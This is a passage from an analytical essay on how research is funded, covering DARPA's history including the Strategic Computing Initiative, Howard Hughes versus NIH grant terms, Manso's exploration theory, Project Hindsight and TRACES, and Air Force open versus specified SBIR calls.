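Among proposals with the same average score, managers tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about. A high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, and a low score from another did little to hurt it. Reviewers seldom called a proposal "creative", but when they did, managers were more likely to fund it than another with the same average. Managers also said in interviews that they gave less weight to reviewers commenting outside their own field. They wanted a variety of technical approaches, which is hard for a reviewer to judge after seeing only a handful of the proposals.

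By the end of 2015, 45 percent of the 165 projects had produced a scientific publication and 42 percent a patent application. About a third had attracted private investment, formed a company or made some other progress towards the market. Projects below the line did about as well as those above it, but the estimates are rough. Those below were 2.6 percentage points more likely to produce a patent application, with a standard error of 11.6 points, so the true difference could be 20 points in either direction. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of their average, projects below the line were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. That could easily be chance, since it was one of fifteen comparisons.

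Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have achieved. The study shows that managers' unpopular choices did about as well as their popular ones in the short run, which is different from showing that managers choose better than panels. It is still useful to know. As Goldstein told Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, critics of the agency tend to assume that risky projects will do worse. (Kearney invests for a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies, which the paper discloses.)

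### The 1960s and the ARPANET

DARPA has not always managed its researchers so closely. In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became the first head of its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office. People then used computers mostly for calculation or military command. Licklider wanted people and computers to think together, and he had a theme for researchers to explore but no detailed plan.

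*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's later work on machine intelligence, says the office gave large grants to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and asked for very little in return. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research at Carnegie Mellon, recalled giving ARPA only a general idea of what his group would do. Once the money came, he said, "we did what we thought was right with it." This was close to funding people rather than projects, except that Licklider and his successors chose the theme.

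Licklider's office helped develop computer graphics, computer networks and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. It also paid little attention to rules that a modern agency would have to follow. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop a proposal for a large computing project, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later went back to MIT to direct it. The office favoured a few universities, which may have drawn money and talent away from people with different ideas.

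The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, came out of the same office, but the researchers it funded hadn't asked for it. By the mid-1960s ARPA was supporting seventeen computer research centres, and connecting them would let them share expensive machines. Robert Taylor, who ran the office until 1969, and Larry Roberts, whom it recruited in 1966, pushed for the network. ARPA's researchers were unenthusiastic when Roberts presented the plan, because they expected a network to use up their time and computing power.

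One of them, Wesley Clark, suggested avoiding this by having a separate small computer at each site handle the messages, so the main computer would not have to. Roberts also learned from the work of Donald Davies in Britain and Paul Baran at RAND about packet switching, which breaks a message into pieces that can travel by different routes. Bolt, Beranek & Newman won the contract, and the first four sites were connected in 1969. Users wanted electronic mail more than shared machines, which Roberts had not expected.

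If ARPA had let its researchers choose, they might not have built the network for some time. But Roberts relied on ideas that he hadn't thought of and couldn't have commissioned. He was also lucky that the network was useful for something besides its original purpose. And his task was better defined than Licklider's theme, since anyone could tell whether two computers were exchanging messages.

### Heilmeier's questions

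Funding became more restrictive during the Vietnam War, when Congress required military research to relate directly to a specific military function. Congress repealed the law a year later, but the Defense Department kept the policy. George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, went further and expected answers to six questions in every proposal.

Some of Heilmeier's questions are reasonable in almost any field, but others depend on people agreeing about what would count as progress. The table shows how an electrician in 1735 might have tried to answer them.

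| What Heilmeier asked about | What the electrician could have answered |
|---|---|
| The limits of current practice | No school could explain attraction, repulsion and conduction together. |
| The state of the technology | He could describe the instruments, but schools disagreed about which results mattered. |
| What was new in the idea | He could explain this fairly easily. |
| How to measure success | He had only his own school's standard. |
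| Milestones and "mid-term" exams | He could set some, but a rival school might consider them irrelevant. |
| How the director would know that the work was progressing | He could report results, but not show that they brought a correct theory closer. |

A project in a field without a paradigm can't give generally acceptable answers to Heilmeier's questions about success, milestones and progress. Its researchers could still promise to run an experiment by a certain date, but Heilmeier might not have funded a project on that basis.

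A group of AI researchers told Heilmeier that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions, and he called this irresponsible. At the start of the 1970s the computing office spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied research, and Heilmeier roughly reversed the proportions. He drastically cut research on speech recognition after it missed its targets, though in the 1980s speech recognition became one of DARPA's more successful areas of AI. Faster computers may explain part of that recovery, so the cut was not necessarily a mistake. Roland and Shiman report general agreement that he forced some useful reforms on AI research.

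DARPA returned to funding people and broad themes in the 1990s. Then Tony Tether, its director from 2001, relied more on "go/no-go" milestones, which a team had to meet to keep its funding. The share of the agency's money going to university researchers fell by half, while its total funding stayed about the same. So people who praise "the DARPA model" may have nearly opposite policies in mind. Comparing the periods can't show which policy was better, because the agency's mission and the available technology changed as well.

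### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, its most ambitious attempt to direct research in a field with unsettled questions. The initiative was meant to produce machine intelligence, and by 1993 it had cost just over $1 billion. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write its history, then withdrew its support before they finished. They never got full access to the agency's files and found many of their best documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements. Azoulay and colleagues still believed in 2018 that Roland and Shiman were the only academic researchers who had ever seen DARPA's internal archives.

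Robert Kahn, who had helped design the ARPANET and now ran the computing office, conceived the programme. He thought computer chips, machines with many processors and AI software were all ready to advance quickly, and he wanted to pay for basic research in all three and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would never fund such an open-ended plan and asked for specific military products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn considered naming the applications in advance something of a fool's errand. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition across North America, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers had known what they would find.

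Cooper won. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan. Japan had recently announced a large programme to build intelligent computers, which made Congress more willing to fund the plan.

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The army would get a self-driving vehicle, the air force a computerised assistant for pilots, and the navy a system for planning battles. Kahn had expected better chips to lead to better computers, then better AI, and eventually uses for it. In the new plan, the military products determined what the AI had to do, and the AI determined what computers and chips researchers had to build.

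The army's vehicle was supposed to travel 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules) with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need to run at least 10 billion instructions a second, while an existing machine could run 30 or 40 million.

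These numerical targets made the plan look like engineering, and a manager could check whether a team had met them. But nobody knew whether a machine that applied more rules more quickly would be able to understand a landscape, or whether rules were the right approach at all. A team could meet every speed target and be no closer to machine intelligence. The vehicle's designers also had to start before anyone had invented the parts they were supposed to use, and the plan didn't explain how new discoveries would reach them in time.

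By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 spoken words with 95 percent accuracy. But that year Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office, and he didn't believe in the plan. He compared DARPA to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it against the current, and wanted it to behave more like a surfer, who waits for a good wave. He thought AI still lacked fundamental ideas, and that spending more on the existing ones couldn't make up for that.

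When Schwartz visited Carnegie Mellon, researchers presented figures on their improvements in speech recognition, navigation and language. He replied that he "didn't see any new ideas". The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, although Schwartz increased the budgets for speech recognition and the university's self-driving vehicle. The researchers had met the kind of standard that Heilmeier wanted, but Schwartz rejected that standard based on his own taste.

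DARPA eventually cancelled the army's vehicle and the pilot's assistant and turned to very fast computers with many processors, which had advanced much more quickly than AI. In 1993 government auditors criticised DARPA for neglecting software and for buying few machines from companies other than its two favoured suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. DARPA let the original programme end quietly, and Congress never asked what had happened to machine intelligence.

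The initiative missed its main goal but still achieved quite a lot. Its research on speech and language met or exceeded the plan's targets, and the navy got two useful planning systems. Some people say a program for organising military transport saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the initiative spent on AI, though Roland and Shiman give no calculation. DARPA also used the initiative to support a service that manufactured small batches of chips, so university researchers and students could test their own designs. By 1988 DARPA estimated that it had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science. The equipment and training were useful whichever approach to AI turned out to be right, and were much closer to what Kahn wanted than to what Cooper promised.

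The planners missed some of the period's most important developments. Kahn and his colleagues paid little attention to the personal computer, which most computer professionals looked down on. DARPA also kept networking out of the initiative for years. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web during the same period with almost no funding. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, which continued important networking research under other budgets.

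Roland and Shiman only briefly mention "the new connectionism", which modelled computers on the network of cells in the brain. They say it influenced the initiative but lost prominence before the end. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which descend from that approach. DARPA's planners failed to recognise its importance in 1983, and Roland and Shiman still had no reason to emphasise it in 2002. Schwartz was probably right that AI needed different ideas, but waiting for a wave wouldn't have helped him identify which idea would produce one.

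Roland and Shiman blame the failure mainly on the initiative's inability to connect its parts. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of their book, suggests that many of the goals may have been premature. The second explanation seems stronger. Better managers might have avoided some of the confusion, since DARPA tried at least eight ways of running the initiative in ten years, but they could not have connected parts that nobody knew how to make. Roland and Shiman come close to saying this when they contrast the initiative with the Apollo programme, whose engineers already had most of what they needed or could see how to get it.

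### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits only research that has a clear practical mission and develops an existing technology few people have explored. Managers must be able to divide the mission into measurable goals and sub-goals. New technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits, so a graph of performance against effort is S-shaped. An ARPA programme belongs near the bottom of the S, where moderate funding might show that a technology deserves much more. The model is most useful where good inventions have trouble reaching the market, as they do in energy.

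These conditions exclude most basic research. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of the American BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain. The goal is clear enough, but nobody has a practical way to measure how much of the brain scientists understand, so a manager couldn't judge a team's progress towards it at a quarterly review.

Reviewing projects with bad measurements can be worse than not reviewing them. Suppose a manager has $30 million, each project costs $1 million a year for three years, and one project in five is good. Without reviews, the manager can fund ten projects and expect two good ones. If the manager instead stops half the projects after a year, the average cost falls to $2 million, so the manager can fund fifteen projects, of which about three are good. With perfect reviews, the manager would keep all three. With reviews no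 better than a coin toss, the manager would keep an average of one and a half, fewer than the two expected without reviews. Reviews increase the number of good projects completed only if the manager keeps more than two-thirds of the good ones.

ARPA-E's battery managers could plausibly do that, because a battery that stores too little energy after a year is a bad sign. In a preparadigmatic field, a good project might look bad by the standards of every school except its own. Licklider's office avoided this danger by hardly reviewing projects, so its record doesn't show that milestones work in such a field. It does suggest that a good manager with a good theme can help before anyone can write down sub-goals. Azoulay and colleagues warn that an agency that gives its staff so much discretion depends heavily on their talent, and that researchers will stop sharing unfinished ideas with managers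 they don't trust.

DARPA's overall performance is hard to judge. A list of famous successes, such as the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, is as weak a guide here as it is for Bell Labs. Publications and patents are easier to count, but they are poor measures for an agency that aims to prevent technological surprises. Azoulay and colleagues suggest more modest tests, in which an ARPA agency could vary how long its managers serve, how often they review projects or how long projects last, and compare the results.

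## Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grant holders

DARPA's rules and mission changed together, so its history is a poor test of the effect of either. American biomedical research offers a better test of funding rules, because scientists in the same fields, often at the same universities, work under different ones. Most depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. A small elite also receives support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared the two groups in *Incentives and Creativity*, and advocates of funding people rather than projects often cite the result.

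Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grant holders both choose their own questions, but they differ in how closely they must keep to their plans and in what happens to them if those plans fail.

### The two contracts

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. The third was an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, and the reviewers thought the introduced DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant ran out. He got them within four years. "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," the next reviewers wrote. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

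Capecchi had applied for an R01, the NIH's standard grant. The table compares its terms with those of a Howard Hughes appointment in the 1990s, as Azoulay and colleagues describe them.

| | NIH R01 grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the money** | A specified project | The scientist's research in general |
| **Usual length** | Three to five years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
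| **Review** | A panel scores a detailed proposal, usually with preliminary results | The scientist submits five papers and a short plan, then defends them in person |
| **After a failed renewal** | The money stops | Funding winds down over two years |
| **Changing direction** | Risky | Encouraged |

Howard Hughes forgave early failure. About 15 percent of 71 investigators lost their appointments at the first review, and 28 percent of the remaining 60 lost theirs at the second. Scientists who had published more, or had written more highly cited papers, did no better at the first review but clearly better at the second, though these samples are small. The investigators' freedom also had limits, because Howard Hughes, like Bell Labs, steered research through its choice of people. Universities nominated the candidates, and Howard Hughes mostly appointed people in a few fields, such as molecular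 biology and immunology.

The NIH and Howard Hughes differ less than they appear to in the table. Azoulay and colleagues called three years typical for an R01, but they were using grants that went back to the 1970s. The blog Nintil points out that fewer than one in ten R01s now run for three years or less. R01 holders also spend some of their money on work they didn't propose, and many Howard Hughes investigators apply for R01s to cover costs that their appointments don't. Nintil guesses that the NIH might be 80 percent "projects" and 20 percent "people", and Howard Hughes 30 percent "projects" and 70 percent "people".

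### Why a funder might tolerate failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) explains in theory why terms like those of Howard Hughes should lead to bolder research. In its model, a worker can use a known method (exploitation), try a new one (exploration) or do nothing in each of two periods. The new method looks worse at first, but a success with it would show that it is probably better.

Suppose the known method pays 50 a period. The new one has a 40 percent chance of paying 100 every period, and otherwise pays nothing. A researcher who faces a review after one period should stay with the known method, because the new one pays only 40 on average. Over two periods, a researcher who fails can go back to the known method, so exploring pays

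0.4 × (100 + 100) + 0.6 × (0 + 50) = 110

on average, compared with 100 for using the known method twice.

With more time, it is worth trying methods that are less likely to be good. In this example, with *n* periods, the new method is worth trying if its chance of being good is above 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in three for two periods and one in eight for seven.

But the extra time helps here only if the researcher is free to switch. A researcher who must stick with the new method for both periods can expect only 0.4 × 200 = 80. Azoulay and colleagues proved a more general version of this. In their model, anyone who would explore with a grant tied to one project would also explore if free to switch, but some would explore only if free to switch. Lengthening an ordinary project grant is therefore not equivalent to funding a person, because the researcher is still tied to the project.

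Dismissal has the same effect as a ban on switching. A researcher who will lose the job after a bad first period also expects 80 from exploring, and so doesn't explore. A funder who wants exploration has to promise in advance to keep people who fail, even if it would then prefer to dismiss them.

People given such a promise may stop working. Manso proposes tolerating early failure but rewarding late success, so that someone who starts badly and finishes well earns more than someone who does the reverse. He does not rule out threatening dismissal, because the threat discourages idleness as well as exploration. Which effect matters more depends on the case.

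Researchers also have to notice when they have failed. If the researcher in the example recognises a bad method only half the time, the value of exploring falls from 110 to 95, and the known method is once more the better choice. With these figures, exploring is better only if the researcher catches more than two-thirds of the failures. Manso therefore thought timely feedback was essential, but it may be hard to get in a preparadigmatic field. But such a field may also have no known method that reliably yields 50, in which case researchers give up less by exploring.

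### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of lemon and sugar, and then saw their profit. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and said he had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so participants who moved there usually did badly at first.

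The researchers varied only how they paid people.

| Payment | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends early if the first ten periods go badly | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

People who earned a share of all their profits mostly fine-tuned the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored a lot but less carefully, and only 55 percent of them kept a full record of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those who were paid for late success. They still did better than the people who earned a share of all their profits. The fixed-wage group was a bit like a permanent professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, who is secure whatever happens.

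This is good evidence about incentives, because Ederer and Manso could vary the payment and nothing else. But the first three groups had only about 50 people each, and the AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* lists a new test, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, as still under way. Success in the task was also far easier to judge than success in research, because everyone agreed on what profit was and the computer reported it after every period. The letter also contained strong hints about where to explore.

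### Finding comparable scientists

Real scientists are harder to compare, because Howard Hughes doesn't choose its investigators at random. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same parts of biology who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

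The groups had the same average career age. Before appointment, however, the Howard Hughes investigators had written an average of 8.5 papers that were among the 1 percent most cited life science papers from the same year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from publications, NIH funding, sex, degree, type of laboratory and similar facts. They dropped four investigators whose records were too good for any prize winner to match, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They gave more weight to the remaining prize winners who most resembled the investigators. Second, they compared how much each scientist's output changed between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

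The table shows how many more papers the investigators produced because of their appointments, according to three versions of the estimate. (The percentages for the first two columns, and for the top quarter, are conversions from the published coefficients.)

| Papers counted | Ignoring selection | Simple before-and-after | Weighted before-and-after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 67% | 24% | 31% |
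| Top 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

Azoulay and colleagues preferred the last column, and people usually quote its bottom figure of 97 percent (often as 96 percent). In every column, the effect is largest for the most cited papers. But only 69 investigators were left in the sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 97 percent estimate runs from roughly 23 to 215 percent.

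For three years after appointment, the investigators did no better than the weighted prize winners, and they began to outperform them only after four or five. This fits the theory, since exploration should produce weaker results at first. A funder who checked the results after three years would have concluded that the appointments made no difference.

### Failures and new topics

If the investigators were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if it did worse, compared with other papers from its year, than anything the scientist had published before appointment. The investigators had 35 percent more flops than the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues thought this was hard to explain if Howard Hughes had merely picked brilliant people and taken credit for them.

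The investigators' higher number of flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems, because they also published more papers of every kind, by 39 percent on the preferred estimate. People who publish more will have more flops even if they take no extra risks, and the share of the investigators' papers that flopped may hardly have changed. A flop is also not necessarily much of a failure. Iva Greenwald, an investigator at Columbia University, had three, but her worst earlier paper was about average for the life sciences, and two of the three flops were only slightly below that.

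Azoulay and colleagues also compared the standard keywords that the National Library of Medicine attaches to papers. Only 8.5 percent of the keywords on the investigators' later papers had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the prize winners. After adjustment, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the overlap was about 10 percent lower for the investigators. The investigators' keywords were about 2.7 percent younger, or around seven months on an average age of 23 years. That difference is small, but Nintil misreads the model when it takes the figure to mean 0.027 years and calls it negligible. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work.

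Eight current and former investigators described how they had used their freedom. Some had waited until their first renewal before trying anything new. Others were eager to start at once on a different disease or animal, and some followed their existing research when it led somewhere unexpected. There is reasonable evidence that the investigators moved into new topics, but it suggests they moved within biology more than into unknown areas.

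### Better contracts or better scientists

Nintil's main objection is that Howard Hughes may have chosen people who were about to do great work anyway. It gives the example of a hundred fund managers with equally good five-year records, some through skill and others through luck. If someone who knows which managers are skilled picks only from those, the picks will do better afterwards than the rest, despite their equal records. The Howard Hughes panels had something like this knowledge because they studied the candidates' work and plans in depth, whereas the statistical model used only simple facts about each scientist. Those facts explained about 16 percent of the variation in who won an appointment.

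Azoulay and colleagues admitted that the panels might have spotted people already on the verge of success. They replied that similar juries had picked the prize winners, and that the two groups had worked on equally novel topics before the appointments. But the prize juries chose people at the start of their independent careers, when there was much less evidence to judge them by. A better reply is that the gap took four years to open after appointment. If selection were the whole explanation, it would probably have opened sooner.

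Nintil also points to the lower estimate of 44 percent, which it reports as 43. That estimate could well be too low, because the investigators had been unusually productive just before appointment and their output would normally have fallen a little afterward. The true effect may be zero if the panels were very good at spotting talent, but a moderate benefit seems more likely than none.

Even if Howard Hughes funding improved investigators' work, the freedom it gave them may not be the reason. Investigators also had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists with NIH grants. They also attracted better junior researchers. The 73 investigators trained 83 people who later won early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners in the comparison group trained only 90. Prestige probably mattered less, because Azoulay found in separate work that an appointment did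 little to increase citations to papers a scientist had already published.

Like Howard Hughes investigators, Fields medallists gained freedom after an elite jury chose them, but their output fell compared with that of similar mathematicians. One possible reason is that the medal is permanent, whereas investigators face a demanding second review, as Manso's theory recommends. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because biologists can turn extra money into a bigger laboratory and mathematicians mostly can't.

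The NIH's Pioneer Award resembles the Howard Hughes program. It gives a scientist about $700,000 a year for five years based on a broad plan. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, for which 94 experts rated nearly 2,000 papers. Overall, the winners did about as well as Howard Hughes investigators, and better than the award's finalists or comparable R01 holders. The finalists are a better comparison group than most, though they started with slightly fewer citations than the winners.

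But for the money it spent on Pioneer Awards, the NIH could have funded enough ordinary R01s to produce about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. A funder who wants a few outstanding papers might still prefer the Pioneer Award, but the evaluation didn't determine which option produces more of them per dollar.

### Longer grants for ordinary professors

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute has since lengthened its appointments to seven years, saying that stable support lets scientists take more risk. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested that idea on a much broader group. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities and asked each to imagine receiving a grant for any research they liked. The amount varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length from two years to ten. The professors then chose from a list of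 five changes the two most important ones the grant would let them make.

Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but on average didn't make them noticeably more likely to choose riskier projects. Only tenured professors became more likely to do so. Each time the grant's length nearly tripled, the effect on risk-taking was about ten percentage points larger for tenured professors than for untenured ones. At that rate, the gap would be about three points for an increase from five years to seven. An assistant professor who comes up for tenure in four years has little use for a grant that allows for failure over seven years.

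Larger grants mostly led professors to expand existing projects. Professors also cared much more about money than time, giving up only about $57,000 of an average $780,000 grant for an extra year. In 2015 one NIH institute began offering grants that were roughly 30 percent longer but 10 to 20 percent smaller. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimated that such a change would alter the chance that a professor chose any given strategy by only about one percentage point. They think grant terms matter more through their effect on who applies.

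The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only about 3 percent of the people invited answered. It didn't test freedom to switch, because every grant included it, and it didn't vary the consequences of failure. It is decent evidence against expecting much from extra years alone, but it provides little evidence about the whole Howard Hughes contract. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that the contract could easily be extended to scientists with "more modest talent". Its detailed feedback also takes a lot of time from a limited number of leading scientists.

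Some economists would rather release money in stages. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a review of the theory, emphasises that staged grants encourage researchers to use money productively. Nintil discusses a model that goes further, in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and quickly drop those that show little promise. Nintil objects that researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing what a funder will tolerate, so if they expect an early cut, they won't propose slow projects. Staged funding can still be tolerant, however, as at Howard Hughes, which judges the first stage leniently.

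In *NIH Peer Review*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso criticised the Pioneer Award because it cannot be renewed. Its winners know that in five years they will be competing for ordinary grants again, so they have reason to avoid risk before then. Azoulay and his colleagues proposed a ten-year grant with a review halfway through, to check that the scientist was exploring, and the possibility of renewal at the end. They also wanted the NIH to test reforms the way it tests drugs, by randomly assigning some applicants or review panels to the new rules. They answered the objection that this would gamble with scientists' careers by arguing that every way of awarding grants already does.

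## Studies of whether funders or researchers should set the topic

Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grant holders both choose their own questions, so comparing them can't show what happens when a funder chooses instead. Several other studies address this more directly. The first two, by American government agencies in the 1960s, seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

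The Department of Defense spent roughly $10 billion on research in science and technology from 1945 to 1963, and in 1965 it began studying what it had gotten for the money. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the full results.

Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of equipment, including missiles, a cargo plane, a howitzer and naval mines. They compared each one with the older system it replaced and looked for parts that depended on new knowledge. Then they asked the engineers who had used this knowledge where they got it, asked that source the same question, and continued until they reached the person who first had the idea. They called each new idea, together with the work of testing it, an event.

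The teams documented 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many. They classified 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Even in the science events, nearly all the researchers were working on an identifiable practical problem. People who mainly wanted to extend knowledge accounted for well under 1 percent of all events.

Early versions of these results circulated from 1966 and were unwelcome at the National Science Foundation, which pays for a lot of research with no practical goal. The foundation commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which worked backwards from five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique for studying unstable molecules). About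 70 percent of the events in these histories were "nonmission" research.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 20 military systems, compared with their predecessors | Five innovations, mostly civilian |
| **How far back it went** | Usually to 1945, or to 1935 for some science | As far as the 1850s |
| **Share of events from undirected research** | Under 1 percent | About 70 percent |

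Most of this disagreement comes from the second row. In Hindsight's data, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The Air Force began developing one of the missiles in 1956 and ordered the cargo plane in 1961. An idea that needed 20 years to reach them must have appeared by 1936 for the missile or 1941 for the plane. Both dates are before the usual starting date and only just within the exception for science. Hindsight would therefore have missed most undirected research that took this long, even if every weapon had depended on it. In TRACES, nonmission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

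A longer window isn't necessarily fairer. Few governments or companies ran mission-directed research in the 1850s, so a study that goes back that far will find mostly undirected work, whatever the best policy is today. An official planning next year's budget can also reasonably ask which research will produce useful results within ten years. Hindsight measured what a new generation of weapons added to the last one, while TRACES measured what an innovation ultimately depended on.

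Some of the gap may also come from differences in how the two studies classified work. For example, Hindsight counted the development of a new material as technology, while TRACES could count it as nonmission research.

Hindsight gave every event equal weight because a transistor is little use in a missile's computer if the other components are large and leaky. Equal weighting makes sense within one missile, but it hides how much some discoveries matter across many missiles. The teams found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally new way of doing something: a type of battery, and the transistor and related devices. According to the final report, the findings should not be treated as a case against fundamental research, and people who knew no wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor.

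Both studies also started from successes, so they can't show which kind of research gives a better return. For that, we would need to know how many projects of each kind failed and how much money each kind received.

### What Hindsight found about direction

Some of Hindsight's findings are about the harm that too much direction can do, although people usually remember it as an argument for directing research. About two-thirds of the events happened before anyone began designing the weapon in which the teams found them, so at most about a third could have been responses to problems that came up during the design. In the areas of science that mattered to the most systems, such as information theory and transistors, most of the work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew a great deal about the problems that design engineers faced, which is close to how Bell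 Labs worked.

The Navaho missile programme is Hindsight's best example of a broad mission. It had demanding goals, and its researchers were free to try several ways of meeting them. The missile never entered service, but engineers later used the programme's work on guidance, computers and rocket engines in other missiles, aircraft and submarines.

A significant number of the important scientific contributions came from outside the circle of recognised experts. The finding most relevant to a field without a paradigm comes from a sample of these contributions, in which the researchers had commonly disagreed with colleagues about which approach was best, left the group and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every scientific discipline needs several sources of money. A single agenda set by leading experts would presumably have left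 these researchers out, but nobody knows how many other dissenters left their groups and turned out to be wrong.

Otherwise, neither study is very informative about preparadigmatic fields. Each began with a finished product, by which time somebody had worked out the question. Most of Hindsight's events also relied on settled science. Fewer than 16 percent of the technology events drew on any science newer than 1935.

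### Open and specified calls at the Air Force

Comparing competitions in which a funder specifies the topic with others in which the same funder leaves it open would be more informative. The US Air Force began running both kinds in May 2018, in its part of a federal programme that pays small companies for research and development. It had always told companies exactly what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. It then added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

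*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares topics set by the funder with topics set by applicants. Better companies are more likely to win, so comparing all winners with all losers would not isolate the effect of winning. The study therefore relies on how the Air Force picks winners. Evaluators independently score each proposal's technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds proposals from the top down until the money runs out.

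Companies just above and just below the line are very similar, and which of them win depends largely on luck, such as a slightly generous evaluator or the size of that round's budget. If narrow winners later do better than narrow losers, the award is probably the reason. Howell and colleagues estimated this effect for 2,283 companies that had never won an award from the programme, giving the most weight to those near the line. They followed the companies until early 2023.

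The table shows how much winning changed a company's chance of each later outcome, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Winning a specified call | Winning an open call |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | No clear effect | +11 |
| Venture capital investment | No clear effect | +12 |
| Patent | Possibly lower | +9 |
| Highly original patent | No clear effect | +7 |
| Another award from the programme | Probably higher | No clear effect |

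(A patent counts as highly original here if it cites earlier patents from a wide range of fields.)

These are large effects. Only about one company in six later won a military contract outside the programme, so a rise of 11 points is a lot, although the estimate is imprecise. Open winners also received just $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the specified calls. The specified awards mainly seem to have helped companies win more awards. Officials already worried about "SBIR mills", companies that live on the programme's money and rarely produce anything the military uses. (SBIR stands for Small Business Innovation Research, the programme's name.)

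Howell and colleagues think $50,000 can have such a large effect because the open calls let companies introduce the military to technologies it hadn't known about, or hadn't known it could use. A company that finds an interested Air Force customer can then tell investors that it may have a very large buyer.

The choice of outcomes somewhat favours the open calls. The open calls encouraged companies to adapt products they were already developing for private customers, which venture capitalists like to fund. Few would invest in a better substitute for silver paint. Military contracts are a fairer test, but Howell and colleagues could match them only to companies, not technologies, so some may have been for other work. Still, the military can't use a technology from the programme without a further contract, so if the specified awards had often produced useful technology, their winners should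 have won more of these contracts.

### Better ideas or different applicants

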